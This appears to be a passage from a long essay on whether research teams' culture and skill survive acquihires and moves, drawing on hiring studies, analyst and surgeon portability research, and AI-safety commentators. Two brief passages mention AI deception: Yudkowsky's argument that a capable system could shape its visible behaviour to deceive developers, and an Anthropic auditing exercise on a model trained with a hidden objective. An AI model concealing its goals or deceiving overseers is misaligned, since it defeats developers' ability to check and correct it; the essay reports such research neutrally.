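If much of what a recruit loses by moving alone is the knowledge she and her colleagues have of each other, a host can avoid that loss by hiring all six team members. The radio experiments support this objection, since the groups that stayed together still had their advantage a week later. The British competition authority reasoned similarly when it treated Inflection's core team as a working business with its own shared know-how. Studies of financial analysts who moved with colleagues tested the idea directly.

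A defender of the group view can reply that routines also depend on people and things outside the team. Nelson and Winter counted equipment and records as part of an organisation's memory. They suggested that a complex machine may embody something like tacit knowledge, because it works although nobody can explain how. The weapons designers relied on skilled machinists and on workers at the production plants who knew how to fill the gaps in a specification. MacKenzie and Spinardi reported that in the late 1980s the plants sent designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a part with a nick or a scratch could still be used. An organisation that hired only the designers would have lacked the plant workers' knowledge of when to ask such questions.

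The group of six has similar supports. An engineer down the corridor logs every change to the data, and Owen would have nothing to look at without that log. Two friends at another university criticise early drafts bluntly because they will never have to share an office with the author. An administrator keeps deadlines out of the two weeks set aside for attacking a result. None of these people belongs to the group, and a host that hired the group would probably not think to ask for them.

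How much a host loses in this way depends on the deal. In a team hire, the old employer keeps the log, the engineer and the administrator, whereas in an acquihire the host gets all three, at least until integration, when it may move the engineer to another department and replace the log with its own system. The friends at the other university may keep reading drafts, unless the new employer's secrecy rules forbid it. Nelson and Winter considered a plant that passes as a working unit from one very large corporation to another, and left open how much this would change its operations. They did suggest that a company with widely separated sites may keep most of its memory at those sites, which would favour leaving a bought team where it is.

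The reply is fair, but it weakens the view. A host can copy a log, hire an engineer and let people keep talking to their friends. If nothing else is missing, a group's culture can be moved, although doing so is expensive and easy to bungle. The evidence supports this weaker claim better than the claim that a move always destroys the culture.

### What a buyer should then expect

If know-how and culture lie mainly in how people work together, hiring members of a group one at a time should bring their skills but little of the group's way of working. A researcher who did outstanding work in the group should do worse for a while after leaving, especially if she depended heavily on her colleagues. A team that moves together should lose less, and least of all if it keeps its tools, records, support staff and outside contacts.

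On the group view, the loss should also depend on who is missing. Five members without Owen might lose most of what made their reviews work, but they might hardly notice the absence of someone whose strengths overlapped with theirs. The old employer could also lose more than the host gained. If each member simply carried a share of the culture, a host that hired five of the six would get about five-sixths of it.

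Performance should recover as people get to know their new colleagues and build new routines, but these routines need not resemble the old ones. An employer who looked only at output might conclude that the team had settled in well, even though it had stopped working in the way that made it worth hiring.

Values fit this view less easily, since one person can hold them alone. Even if the view is right, Owen could care as much about the truth of a result after moving as he did before, though this would have less effect, at least until his new colleagues learned to listen to him.

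Either of two cases would be strong evidence against this view. In the first, a recruit arrives alone and within a few months has her new colleagues working as her old group did. In the second, a whole team moves with its machines, records and support staff but loses its habits anyway, even though it kept everything that should have preserved them.

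## The view that a buyer without the skill cannot recognise it

The host needs to ask whether Owen's way of working moves with him only if it has hired him, and an outsider would probably have chosen Ruth. Several writers on technology think this kind of mistake is normal. They think organisations often fail to acquire a rare skill because they lack it themselves and so pick the wrong people.

On this view, few people have the skill, but many more appear to have it because employers pay well for it, and some of these people sincerely believe they do. Their results would eventually expose them, but results take years and the host has to choose now. In the meantime, only someone with the skill can tell an expert from a good imitation. A host without it therefore chooses almost blindly among people who look right, and a bigger budget mainly attracts more such people. Most of this is common sense,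 but the claim that recognising the skill requires having it is contentious.

### The design paradox

Paul Graham, a programmer who later co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, called this problem the design paradox in *Great Hackers* (2004). He used it to explain why American cars were ugly. Executives with bad taste could not fix the cars by hiring a great designer, he argued, because they could not recognise one. A portfolio would not help, since judging it takes the taste they lack. He thought prizes and past jobs were little better as evidence, because they depended mostly on fashion and connections.

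In *The 18 Mistakes That Kill Startups* (2006), Graham blamed bad programmers for killing most of the e-commerce start-ups that failed in the 1990s. Their founders were business people who chose programmers on evidence such as a Microsoft certificate, then wondered why their competitors were so much faster. Graham was about to advise such founders to find a good programmer to help them hire, but realised they would have no way of choosing that programmer either.

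Graham offered no data for this, and a car maker may have reasons other than bad taste for building a dull car. His own stories also complicate the argument. When he first met Trevor Blackwell, whom he later considered a great programmer, he thought he was "a complete idiot". Graham concluded that even good programmers cannot recognise one another from a CV or a conversation, and can judge a programmer only by working with him on something. In *Taste for Makers*, he reported a similar complaint from a friend who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and could see that many applicants were clever, but not whether they had any taste.

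So even a skilled judge can't recognise the skill on paper and has to work alongside the candidate. Many employers arrange neither a skilled judge nor time working together.

### An adviser or a co-founder

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied Graham's paradox to computer security in an invented dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. She worries that somebody will trick the drones into giving their money away, and hopes that an expert adviser could prevent it. Coral, a security specialist, tells her that this would not work.

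Coral distinguishes ordinary paranoia from security mindset, which is rarer. Many good programmers have ordinary paranoia, the ability to imagine an attack and add a defence against it. Someone with security mindset looks for the shaky assumptions on which a whole design rests, and changes the design instead of adding defences one by one.

Coral thinks an adviser with this ability would still fail. Secure software takes longer to build (she guesses two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less) and must do fewer things. The adviser would have to win an argument over each of these sacrifices with a chief executive who fears a competitor will launch first, and would soon run out of influence. For a project as hard as a secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced professionals working full-time with high authority. One of them should be a co-founder, and on a project like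 Amber's, any founders without the skill must trust that person.

Much of this concerns power inside a company, but it also affects whether the company can recognise the skill. A co-founder who has the skill can choose the other specialists. Investors choosing a specialist for the company would probably be fooled by a serious-looking man who talks about how worried he is and shows them a slide of forbidden passwords. A real expert is at a disadvantage against him because so much of her advice is expensive and unwelcome.

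Yudkowsky wrote both parts of the dialogue and has Coral win every exchange, so it is an argument, not evidence. One reader replied with a real case from an unnamed medical-equipment maker, which had put one of its own developers in charge of security. He attended courses and hackers' conferences and hired consultants for projects, and after some years he could judge the consultants' work and recruit capable specialists. If the story is accurate, a company that lacks a skill can learn to recognise it by training somebody it already trusts. The same reader wrote that the security staff at another company had too little influence and eventually left.

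### The king and the dairy farmer

John Wentworth, a data scientist turned independent researcher, extended the argument to expertise of every kind. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), he compared Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, with Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer. That same year, Jesty protected his wife and children from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. Louis could have paid any price for this knowledge, but he had no way to tell Jesty from the faith healers and physicians offering other remedies. Wentworth concluded that buyers have to understand such things themselves, although he warned that learners will also meet people teaching the bogus version.

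The history supports Wentworth less than it first appears to. Doctors already knew how to protect people by inoculating them with smallpox itself, though this was more dangerous than using cowpox. In 1721 a royal doctor tried it on six condemned prisoners in London, and all six survived. Louis XVI had himself inoculated within weeks of Louis XV's death. No one at either court could have explained why inoculation worked, but they could judge it by how many people survived.

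Imitators don't last long when a buyer can check results, for example by counting survivors. Yudkowsky's best-known version of the argument concerns a field where he thinks nobody can check results in time. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that paying "$5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses" from other disciplines would not produce great work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Legible geniuses are people whose talent is easy to verify because their fields soon show which results are good. They may do less well where feedback is slow. He argued that they probably don't know where the real difficulties of alignment lie, and that neither they nor their funders can tell good alignment work from bad.

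He conceded that highly talented people who were genuinely interested and had done the reading stood a better chance than somebody picked at random, especially if they were still in their twenties. He had somewhat more hope for a credible promise to pay well for good work after it was done. Somebody would still have to judge the work, but they would be judging a finished piece, perhaps with years of hindsight, instead of guessing what a person might achieve.

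Yudkowsky added that the funders could not tell good work from bad unless he stood over them and evaluated everything himself. He may have been right, but a charlatan could make the same claim. If only people with the skill can recognise it, an outsider has no particular reason to believe someone who makes this argument.

### Two candidates in a hundred

Much depends on how often the assessor passes unskilled people by mistake. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply to a host, and 20 of them have the skill it wants. The assessor passes 16 of those 20 (80%) and mistakenly passes 98 of the other 980 (10%), so only 14% of the 114 who pass have the skill. If she mistakenly passed just 1% of the unskilled, about ten of them would get through, and 62% of those who passed would have the skill.

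Before the assessment, the odds that a candidate has the skill are 1 to 49. If the assessor passes 80% of skilled candidates and 10% of unskilled ones, the odds for a candidate who passes are eight times higher, at 8 to 49. Cutting the pass rate for unskilled candidates to 1% would raise those odds to 80 to 49. Passing every skilled candidate, with the unskilled pass rate still at 10%, would help far less, raising the share of passing candidates who have the skill from 14% to only 17%.

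A second assessor, no better than the first, would raise it to 57% if the two made their mistakes independently. But if a confident manner and the right vocabulary fooled the first assessor, they will probably fool the second as well, and the host will gain little from paying for both. Imitators also learn what assessors look for, so a test that lets through 1% of them this year may let through more next year.

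An organisation that buys a team of six makes one judgement instead of the six it would make by hiring them individually. If that judgement is wrong, it gets six people who only appear to have the skill.

### What research on hiring has found

Psychologists have measured how well hiring methods predict job performance. They express the result as a correlation, which is 0 if a method predicts nothing and 1 if it predicts perfectly. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of these studies. They reported a correlation of 0.54 for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job. The figure was 0.51 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, and 0.38 for unstructured ones.

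Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that such figures were too high. Employers can observe the performance only of people they have hired, who differ less from one another than the applicants did, and earlier researchers had overcorrected for this. The revised estimates were 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

A correlation of 0.42 is useful to an employer filling a hundred ordinary jobs, but less useful for finding a rare skill. If interview scores and true ability both follow a bell curve, only about 13% of candidates who score in the top 2% would also be in the top 2% for ability. An employer using one of the best methods known would do about as badly as the poor assessor in the invented example.

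Most of these studies measured performance by asking supervisors to rate their staff, so they show how to predict which recruits a supervisor will rate highly. If the supervisor cannot tell good work from bad, a method might predict the ratings accurately and still select imitators.

### Borrowing someone else's judgement

But people do recognise skills they lack. Anybody with a pencil can confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633, even if they could not have found those two factors. The Glasgow physicists could not measure sapphire as well as Checkhov, but they had grounds to trust him because his predictions held up. This shows that a buyer can recognise a skill with less expertise than it takes to practise it. It does not show that a complete outsider could, because the Glasgow group were trained physicists with the apparatus in front of them.

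Buyers can start with published work. Other researchers can try to reproduce it, which weeds out some imitators, but a paper by six authors doesn't show which of them found the mistakes. One advantage of hiring all six is that the buyer has less need to know. It can rely on the group's record even if one member deserves much of the credit.

A trial project comes closer to what Graham recommended. AMD's engineers, for example, had some chance to see how the World Labs team worked before AMD agreed to buy the company. A trial reveals skill and some habits, although people tend to behave better than usual during one.

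Employers also rely heavily on referrals. In *How to hire*, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, advised founders to ask a recruit for the names of everyone else they should try to hire as soon as they were sure she was a star. This might work because, in the invented example, if 20% of the people she names have the skill, instead of 2%, then 67% of those the same poor assessor picks will have it. But the employer has to be right about the first star. An imitator will recommend people who impressed him, and the employer may fill a department with other imitators.

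The remaining option is to ask outsiders who have the skill to judge the candidates. MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers mentor people entering AI safety, does this routinely. In one job notice, MATS described staff who would ask mentors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere about the talent those mentors needed, then coordinate evaluations and manage the reviewers. In another, *Recruiting Lead*, it asked for somebody comfortable with the field but not necessarily a technical expert. A recruiter without the skill can run a good process as long as people who have it read the applications.

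Graham objected that a buyer who cannot choose an expert cannot choose a judge either. Borrowing a judge moves the problem back a step but may also make it smaller. The host needs only one or two judges, so it can spend far longer choosing them. It can test them on old cases, for instance by giving them ten forgotten, anonymised papers, five of which later turned out to be wrong. It can also have rival experts criticise one another's work in front of it and note which objections nobody answers, though this favours good debaters. The regress ends when the host reaches something it can check for itself. If there is no such thing, several judges may agree only because they were trained the same way.

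All this takes money and time, but *Things I Wish They'd Taught Me When I Was Younger* points out that the effort needed to find out who is competent is finite and often worthwhile. A company ready to spend billions on a team can afford a few million to check whether the team is any good, though it may not have months to spare if a competitor is bidding for the same people.

AI safety may have too few people who can judge candidates well. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reported that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones and were therefore extremely selective. The same senior researchers usually have to assess candidates too. One of MATS's proposals was standard evaluations by mentors. MATS described its report as a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study.

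*The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, said that people who are not great researchers can often manage research very well. This is a reason not to require research skill of everyone in charge, but a good manager may still need help choosing researchers.

### Early and late feedback

Some safety research gives feedback quickly enough for an outsider to follow. If a researcher claims that she can get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent despite its safeguards, she can demonstrate it that afternoon. A host can also plant a fault and see who finds it, which gives a result any executive could understand. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had less access to the model, did not.

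Such tests can miss important skills. A burglar who opens an office's front door in ten seconds is good with locks, but he may not know about the unlocked window at the back. Likewise, a researcher who finds planted faults may be poor at deciding which faults to worry about. A demonstration also helps only if the people in charge accept what it means. When one reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue suggested paying outsiders to break into the drones, another replied that companies often refuse to pay for flaws that don't look serious to the person in charge.

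Feedback comes late, or never, on the questions that worry Yudkowsky most, such as whether a safety method will still work on systems much more capable than today's. MIRI published his argument that a sufficiently aware system could choose its visible behaviour to deceive its developers, so they could not tell what it is like by watching how it behaves. Suppose a researcher tests a new model for a month and finds nothing wrong. The model may be safe, or she may be bad at finding problems, and her report would look the same either way. If she missed problems, her report might even please her employer more than one from a better researcher.

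*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), a synthesis of 31 interviews, found that the largest AI developers particularly wanted experienced experimentalists to clear a backlog of experiments. Employers can assess much of that skill early by giving candidates an experiment to run. If the view in this section is right, developers would probably choose experimentalists fairly well but be much worse at choosing people to decide which experiments are worth running. Developers whose leaders have done safety research would probably be better at choosing those people.

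Values are hard to assess for another reason. An interviewer can plant a fault in a model, but he can't easily stage a choice between honesty and a release date in which the candidate believes she has something to lose. She may have faced such a choice in the past. A buyer without technical skill can appreciate that someone withdrew her most celebrated paper after finding her own mistake in it, and an imitator is unlikely to have done this for appearances. But most candidates, including many who would do the same, have never had to make such a choice.

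## The view that the host's leaders and rewards decide what survives

A fourth view of hiring for culture holds that what the host's managers reward and punish matters more than anything new hires bring with them. People in a new job soon notice what earns money, promotion and respect there. Most of them come to do it, and those who refuse tend to leave. Suppose a host has chosen well and hired all six members of the research group, none of whom has ever had to choose between an honest result and a release date. When they face that choice, the host's managers will decide what happens to those who choose honesty.

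On this view, the researcher who tested her findings because her supervisor asked about it every Friday is typical, since most people's good habits depend to some degree on someone asking about them.

Jennifer Chatman (1991) followed 171 newly recruited auditors at eight large American accounting firms and found that those whose firms worked hardest to socialise them came to hold values closer to the firm's. Those whose values had matched from the start were more satisfied and stayed longer. The recruits were junior staff, however, and a senior researcher with several other offers has less need to adapt.

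### What leaders do and what they say

Edgar Schein thought that leaders instil a group's assumptions mainly through their conduct. *Embedding Mechanisms*, a short summary of the 2010 edition of his book, lists six main things staff learn from: what leaders regularly attend to and measure, how they react in a crisis, where they put resources, what they teach and model, how they hand out rewards and status, and whom they recruit, promote and "excommunicate". Organisation charts, procedures and published statements of values help only if they are consistent with that conduct.

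In a hypothetical case, the group of six joins a company whose director asks them every Monday when the next result will be ready, but never what the last two-week attack on a result turned up. By spring the group spends only one week on each attack. Four days before a launch, Hanna finds that the main claim rests on too small a sample. The director thanks her warmly and launches anyway. In December he promotes the colleague who finished the most projects. He has never spoken against checking, and he may sincerely believe he favours it.

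The management scholar Steven Kerr called this the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, printed a similar warning that when military leaders' conduct doesn't match their stated vision, subordinates no longer know what those leaders value.

Schein drew his account largely from years of advising companies. It is hard to refute, because anyone looking back at a culture can find something a leader did to explain it. Schein thought leaders had the most power over culture when they founded the organisation. In an older company, the culture has already influenced who gets to lead, so the director in the example may be rewarding speed because speed got him promoted.

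### People who do not fit

Benjamin Schneider, an American psychologist, argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that an organisation's culture persists through the people who join and leave. People apply to places where they expect to feel at home (attraction). Managers pick applicants who seem to suit the place (selection). Some recruits turn out not to fit and leave (attrition). The staff therefore grow more alike over the years, and a new group that differs from them gradually disappears.

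This could happen quickly, without anyone changing anyone else's mind. Suppose a host loses 10% of the staff who fit each year and 40% of those who don't. After three years it would still have 73 of every 100 who fit, but only 22 of every 100 who don't. A team of six misfits would be down to one or two, and recruiters would have filled the empty places with people who suited the host.

In 1998 Schneider and his colleagues compared personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers in 142 organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to resemble one another. That fits the theory but does not show that attrition was the cause, since similar people may have applied to the same organisation. The study also measured personality rather than values.

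Whether its new staff adapt or leave, the buyer loses the habit it paid for, but it should still care which happens, because people who leave take their values with them and may use them elsewhere, perhaps at a competitor. Schneider worried that organisations in which everyone was alike might fail to notice that the world had changed. This is a good reason to buy a team that thinks differently, but it also suggests that the organisations with the most to gain from such a team will find it hardest to keep one.

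### The Stanford start-ups

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), a study from Stanford University, examines what happens when leaders change the terms on which their staff joined. It draws on interviews with the founders of technology companies in Silicon Valley, nearly all of which were no more than ten years old. Interviewers asked each founder whether they had begun with "an organizational model or blueprint" in mind. Two researchers independently sorted the answers by what was meant to keep employees at the firm, how the firm would choose them, and how it would control their work. These categories allowed 36 combinations, but many of the answers fell into five.

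| Model | What keeps people | How the firm chooses them | What keeps work on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Fit with the group | Colleagues and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the role | Formal procedures |
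| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | The boss's supervision |

An elite research team would usually be closest to the star model, which was common among the medical and research firms and rare elsewhere.

The interviewers put the same question to each company's current chief executive, and the researchers counted how many of the three answers differed from the founder's. Companies where more had changed lost more staff. The estimates imply that a company that had changed all three lost about 14 percentage points more of its workforce each year than one that had changed nothing, when the average firm lost 13%. (Baron and colleagues gave the gap as 3.92 points. But they had analysed the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between two roots when they needed the difference between two squares.)

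The people who left seem to have been mainly long-serving staff. The companies did not report who had left, but those that had changed their model had more staff who had arrived in the past six months and fewer who had been there for five years. A new chief executive made little difference to turnover once the researchers allowed for a change of model. Companies with high turnover later increased their revenue more slowly.

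The researchers did not know when each company had changed its model, so some may have changed it because people were already leaving. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, avoided part of this problem by recording the change first and then following 154 companies until June 2001. Twenty-eight failed, meaning they closed, vanished or were sold in distress. Changing the model roughly tripled the risk of failure at any given time. Appointing an outsider as chief executive without changing the model had no appreciable effect on that risk. Neither change clearly affected a company's chance of going public. No company founded on the commitment model failed, but there were only about 11.

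Money trouble could still explain some of this. Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that companies often changed how they managed staff to cut costs. A company short of cash may tighten its controls and also fail. Hannan and colleagues allowed for revenue and venture capital, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

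The results support Schneider better than they support the idea that people adapt to whatever their employer rewards. When the terms changed, many long-serving employees apparently left rather than adapt. The results also suggest that a way of managing people can outlast the founder who introduced it, provided the next chief executive keeps it.

These studies are less informative about bought teams. The researchers recorded what founders and chief executives had in mind, not how employees worked, and studied companies that had changed from within. Hannan said that bureaucratic control suits a company better as it grows, but that moving to it from a star or commitment model is dangerous. A star team that joins a big corporation makes much the same change at once. Turnover was very high at the only company in the turnover analysis that had gone from the star model to bureaucracy, but a single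 case is weak evidence.

### Reliability as a priority

In 2023, Raymond Arnold, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, made a related argument about AI developers. Some developers plan to use each generation of AI systems to help make the next one safe. Arnold asked what kind of organisation could carry out this plan, leaving aside whether it could work technically. He argued that before each step, somebody has to ask whether the next system is safe to run, and everyone with power, including the leading engineers, has to be ready to stop indefinitely.

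He thought ordinary management problems would get in the way. Employees with nothing to do during a pause worry about losing their jobs, so their managers put off the conversation. Engineers who don't believe in the danger bypass the safety procedures. Researchers who disagree with a pause can take what they know to a less careful competitor.

Arnold compared the task with running what scholars call a high-reliability organisation, such as a nuclear power station or an aircraft carrier, where crews do complicated and dangerous work with very few accidents. His impression was that people at AI companies ranked this kind of reliability somewhere in their top seven priorities, and he argued that it would not happen unless it was in the top three. He reasoned that an organisation can pursue only a few things seriously, and that changing a culture takes constant attention from someone with the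 chief executive's backing. To show how long this takes, he cited a group of Iowa hospitals that reported far fewer serious accidents after about eight years of effort, though he wasn't sure he believed the figures.

He admitted that "top three" was a strong claim, and it rested mainly on his own decade of trying to change how groups behave. One reader offered some support with a story about a laboratory that handled dangerous viruses. The staff had advanced degrees and had completed a month of safety training and an exam, but they still put off replacing the filters in their protective suits, apparently because nothing had gone wrong. Another reader doubted that any company would build such a culture unless a regulator forced it to. If so, the rewards that matter most may come from outside the host.

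On Arnold's argument, a developer that bought a careful team and left everyone else as they were would gain little reliability, because the product staff could press ahead however long the team spent checking its own work. In a 2017 statement reproduced in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), MIRI likewise listed "trustworthy command" among the things an adequate project would need, alongside security mindset and a heavy emphasis on alignment. MIRI said it knew of no project that had them all.

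### Whose aims safety researchers serve

In a 2025 essay, Joe Rogero explained why he always says no when software engineers ask him whether they should work for a leading AI developer. Some of them hope to do safety research there and refuse any other work. Rogero thought the company would favour safety research that helped it make its systems more powerful, or that gave it an excuse to do so. He thought it probably wouldn't force them to make the systems more powerful, so their plan guarded against the wrong danger.

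One of Rogero's examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much to develop the method, which turned out to make chatbots good enough to sell. Rogero also thought that the pressure to advance could distort everything employees "think, do, and say".

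His point about the choice of projects does not depend on anyone's values changing. A researcher may care as much about safety in her fifth year as in her first, and still have spent all five years on projects that management liked. But a profitable method can also make systems safer, so commercial use alone does not show that her work was wasted.

The claim about distorted judgement is harder to assess because outsiders mostly hear what employees choose to say. Rogero noted that many safety-minded people had left OpenAI. Those who left on principle are evidence that the company had not changed their values, but OpenAI also lost their contributions.

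Defenders of such jobs reply that a company without these people would be worse. If a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less worried will probably take it. Colleagues who build more powerful systems may take the risks more seriously if they have lunch every day with somebody who studies them. An insider can also put objections in writing, warn the public if the company behaves recklessly, and already be there if its internal politics shift.

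Rogero accepted some of this, and credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with important safety research that he would like to see more of. But he thought companies would keep their most sensitive information from junior recruits, and that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. Insiders who want to keep their positions have to limit their objections. The security adviser in Yudkowsky's dialogue faced a similar problem, since she would soon have used up her influence.

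The defenders compare a company that has safety researchers with one that doesn't, while Rogero also asks what the same people could achieve elsewhere. Both could be right if insiders get their way on many small decisions but not on the few that would delay a release. Neither side has counted the decisions that insiders changed, and the dismissals and resignations at AI companies are only a partial record of the ones they failed to change.

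### A careful team under a host that pays for speed

Suppose a host buys the group of six because it checks its results so thoroughly, then pays bonuses for speed. If leaders and rewards decide what survives, the members' skills should last, since the host has good reason to use them, and so should any habits that take no extra time or effort. But the group should spend less than its usual two weeks looking for faults in each result, at first only near deadlines and later all the time. This should happen even if the six still sit together and have kept their change log, their engineer and their administrator. On the group view, however, a team with all its supports intact should keep most of its ways of working.

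Little may happen in the first months, while the host's leaders are still proud of the purchase and no check has delayed anything expensive. After the first dispute over an expensive delay, the members who care most about checking will probably lose the argument and start to leave, perhaps once they can sell the shares they received in the deal. The rest will probably adapt. A survey three years later would then find a contented team, because the unhappy members would have left.

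Keeping a team separate should matter less than who decides its pay and promotions. Six people in their own building would change how they work if their new director judged them only on releases. They might keep their habits even when scattered across the host if their old leader still judged their work. Fei-Fei Li's direct line to AMD's chief executive could therefore protect World Labs' ways of working better than a separate office would. A leader with enough authority might also change what the host rewards, as some newcomers have done.

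A team that kept delaying its own releases for years, under managers who rewarded speed, would be strong evidence against this view. The view's defenders might answer that the members were working for the respect of researchers elsewhere, which is also a reward. That would sometimes be true, since scientists care what their field thinks of them. But if anything a person cares about counts as a reward, no behaviour could contradict the view, and it would give a buyer no guidance. The view is useful only if it is limited to rewards the host controls.

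## Whether performance survives a move, alone or with a team

Studies of people who changed employers help to show whether culture moves with its people or belongs to the group. Researchers call the degree to which performance survives such a move its *portability*. They have measured it among stock analysts, heart surgeons and inventors, whose work is unusually well recorded.

### Wall Street's star analysts

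A bank's stock analysts each follow the companies in one industry and advise big investors, such as pension funds, on which shares to buy. The job looks unusually easy to move between banks, because an analyst who changes banks usually stays in New York, covers the same industry and writes for the same clients. In Wall Street interviews for *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), 85% of respondents said that an analyst's performance did not depend on her bank.

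Star analysts appear to do worse after changing employers. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks money managers which analysts have helped them most, and names a top three and a runner-up in each industry. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the list in 1996. Groysberg and colleagues counted as a star anyone who made it between 1988 and 1996, and followed the rankings of these 1,052 analysts at 78 banks. Of those who changed employer, 46% did poorly in the year after the move. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. Paul Mlotok, for example, ranked first for international oil stocks in 1988 and third the next year, after he left Salomon Brothers for Morgan Stanley.

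Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, compared different kinds of move.

| Kind of move | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|
| Alone | Among the steepest falls |
| With colleagues | No significant fall |
| To a weaker bank | Among the steepest falls |
| To an equal bank | A fall that lasted two years |
| To a stronger bank | No significant fall |

The group view predicts this difference between moving alone and moving with colleagues. The colleagues included salespeople and traders as well as other analysts, so a star who brought them kept much of her working life intact. However, finding no significant fall among stars who moved with colleagues does not rule out a modest decline, which is easy to miss if few people move this way.

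The rest of the table is harder to fit to either view. Analysts who moved to a stronger bank also left familiar colleagues behind, but they kept their rankings. Those rankings didn't improve, despite the new bank's greater resources. Perhaps the resources made up for what the analysts had lost, although an analyst already near the top of a list of four has little room to rise. By the third year, analysts who moved to an equal bank had caught up with the stars who never moved, so they could apparently rebuild whatever they had lost.

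Some of what the stars lost was mundane. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that her old assistant would have found in under an hour. New colleagues also caused some of the trouble by resenting the stars' pay, avoiding them and withholding information. Stars' performance fell most when a bank hired them to strengthen an existing team or start a new business, and did not fall when it hired them to fill a vacancy. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* (Groysberg and Lee, 2009) reported a similar pattern. The performance of stars hired to start new activities fell lastingly, though bringing colleagues could reduce the decline, while that of stars hired to reinforce existing work fell only briefly.

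### Who moves

People who change jobs are not a random sample of the people who could. Groysberg, Nanda and Prats (2007) found in *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?* that star analysts were less likely than other analysts to move to another firm, so the stars who did move may have been unusual. Some may have sensed that their best years were over, and others may have attracted an offer because of a lucky year. Suppose an analyst who usually ranks third comes first through luck, and a rival firm hires her. The next year she ranks third again. She would have dropped back even if she had stayed, but people would attribute the drop to the move.

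Groysberg and colleagues had two protections against this mistake. They compared the movers with stars who stayed, some of whom must also have had lucky years, and they studied an occupation in which a move changes little apart from the employer. These protections reduce the risk but don't remove it, because rivals may bid mainly for people who have just had their luckiest year.

Luck of this kind should affect analysts equally whether they move alone or with colleagues, so it does not easily explain the difference between the two groups. But colleagues may be more willing to follow someone whose career is still going well, and a strong bank can be more selective in hiring. Part of the apparent benefit of moving with a team, or to a better firm, could therefore come from differences in which analysts get to make those moves.

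Women were an exception to the general decline. Groysberg wrote in *Transferable skills?*, a 2011 column for the business school magazine IESE Insight, that female stars often continued to thrive after a move. He thought they had learned to rely less on their firms' internal networks, which men often dominated, and that they chose new employers more carefully. His first explanation fits the group view well, because people who depended less on their colleagues had less to lose by leaving them. The second again suggests that the people who move are not a random sample.

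In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt, forcing many to leave who would otherwise have stayed. After the bankruptcy, inventors who depended on teams produced fewer and less influential patents. However, inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. Their success suggests that joint know-how can sometimes survive the loss of the old employer, although they chose whom to move with, and people who work well together are presumably more likely to move together.

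Moving as a team does not guarantee success either. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in February 1990, the head of its equity business, Arthur Kirsch, picked 70 of its professionals and took them with him to County NatWest, the American securities arm of a British bank. According to Groysberg and colleagues, most of the stars had left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there, and Kirsch resigned in December 1992.

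### Surgeons at more than one hospital

In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano avoided much of the difficulty of studying movers by studying people who work in several places at once. Many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania are contractors who operate at two or more hospitals in the same few months. The nurses, anaesthetists and technicians usually belong to the hospital, so Huckman and Pisano could separate the surgeon's skill from its setting.

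Their working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), describes the method in detail. They had records of more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations from 1994 and 1995, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons divided their time between hospitals. They measured performance by whether the patient died in hospital, after allowing for how ill the patient had been beforehand.

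Surgeons who operate more often tend to have better results. For each hospital where a surgeon worked, Huckman and Pisano counted the operations she had done there and elsewhere in the previous quarter. In their basic estimate, ten more operations at the same hospital were associated with about 10% lower odds of death for her patients there in the next quarter. Ten more at other hospitals were associated with a reduction of less than 1%, which they could not distinguish from zero. If practice improved only the surgeon, it should have helped her patients equally wherever she got it.

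An individual surgeon's results could differ greatly between hospitals. One surgeon lost one of his 143 patients (0.7%) at one hospital and five of his 74 (6.8%) at another, and his adjusted death rate was still five times as high at the second. But Huckman and Pisano picked him because the difference was so large, and with so few deaths, chance may explain much of it. Their evidence is the combined results of thousands of operations.

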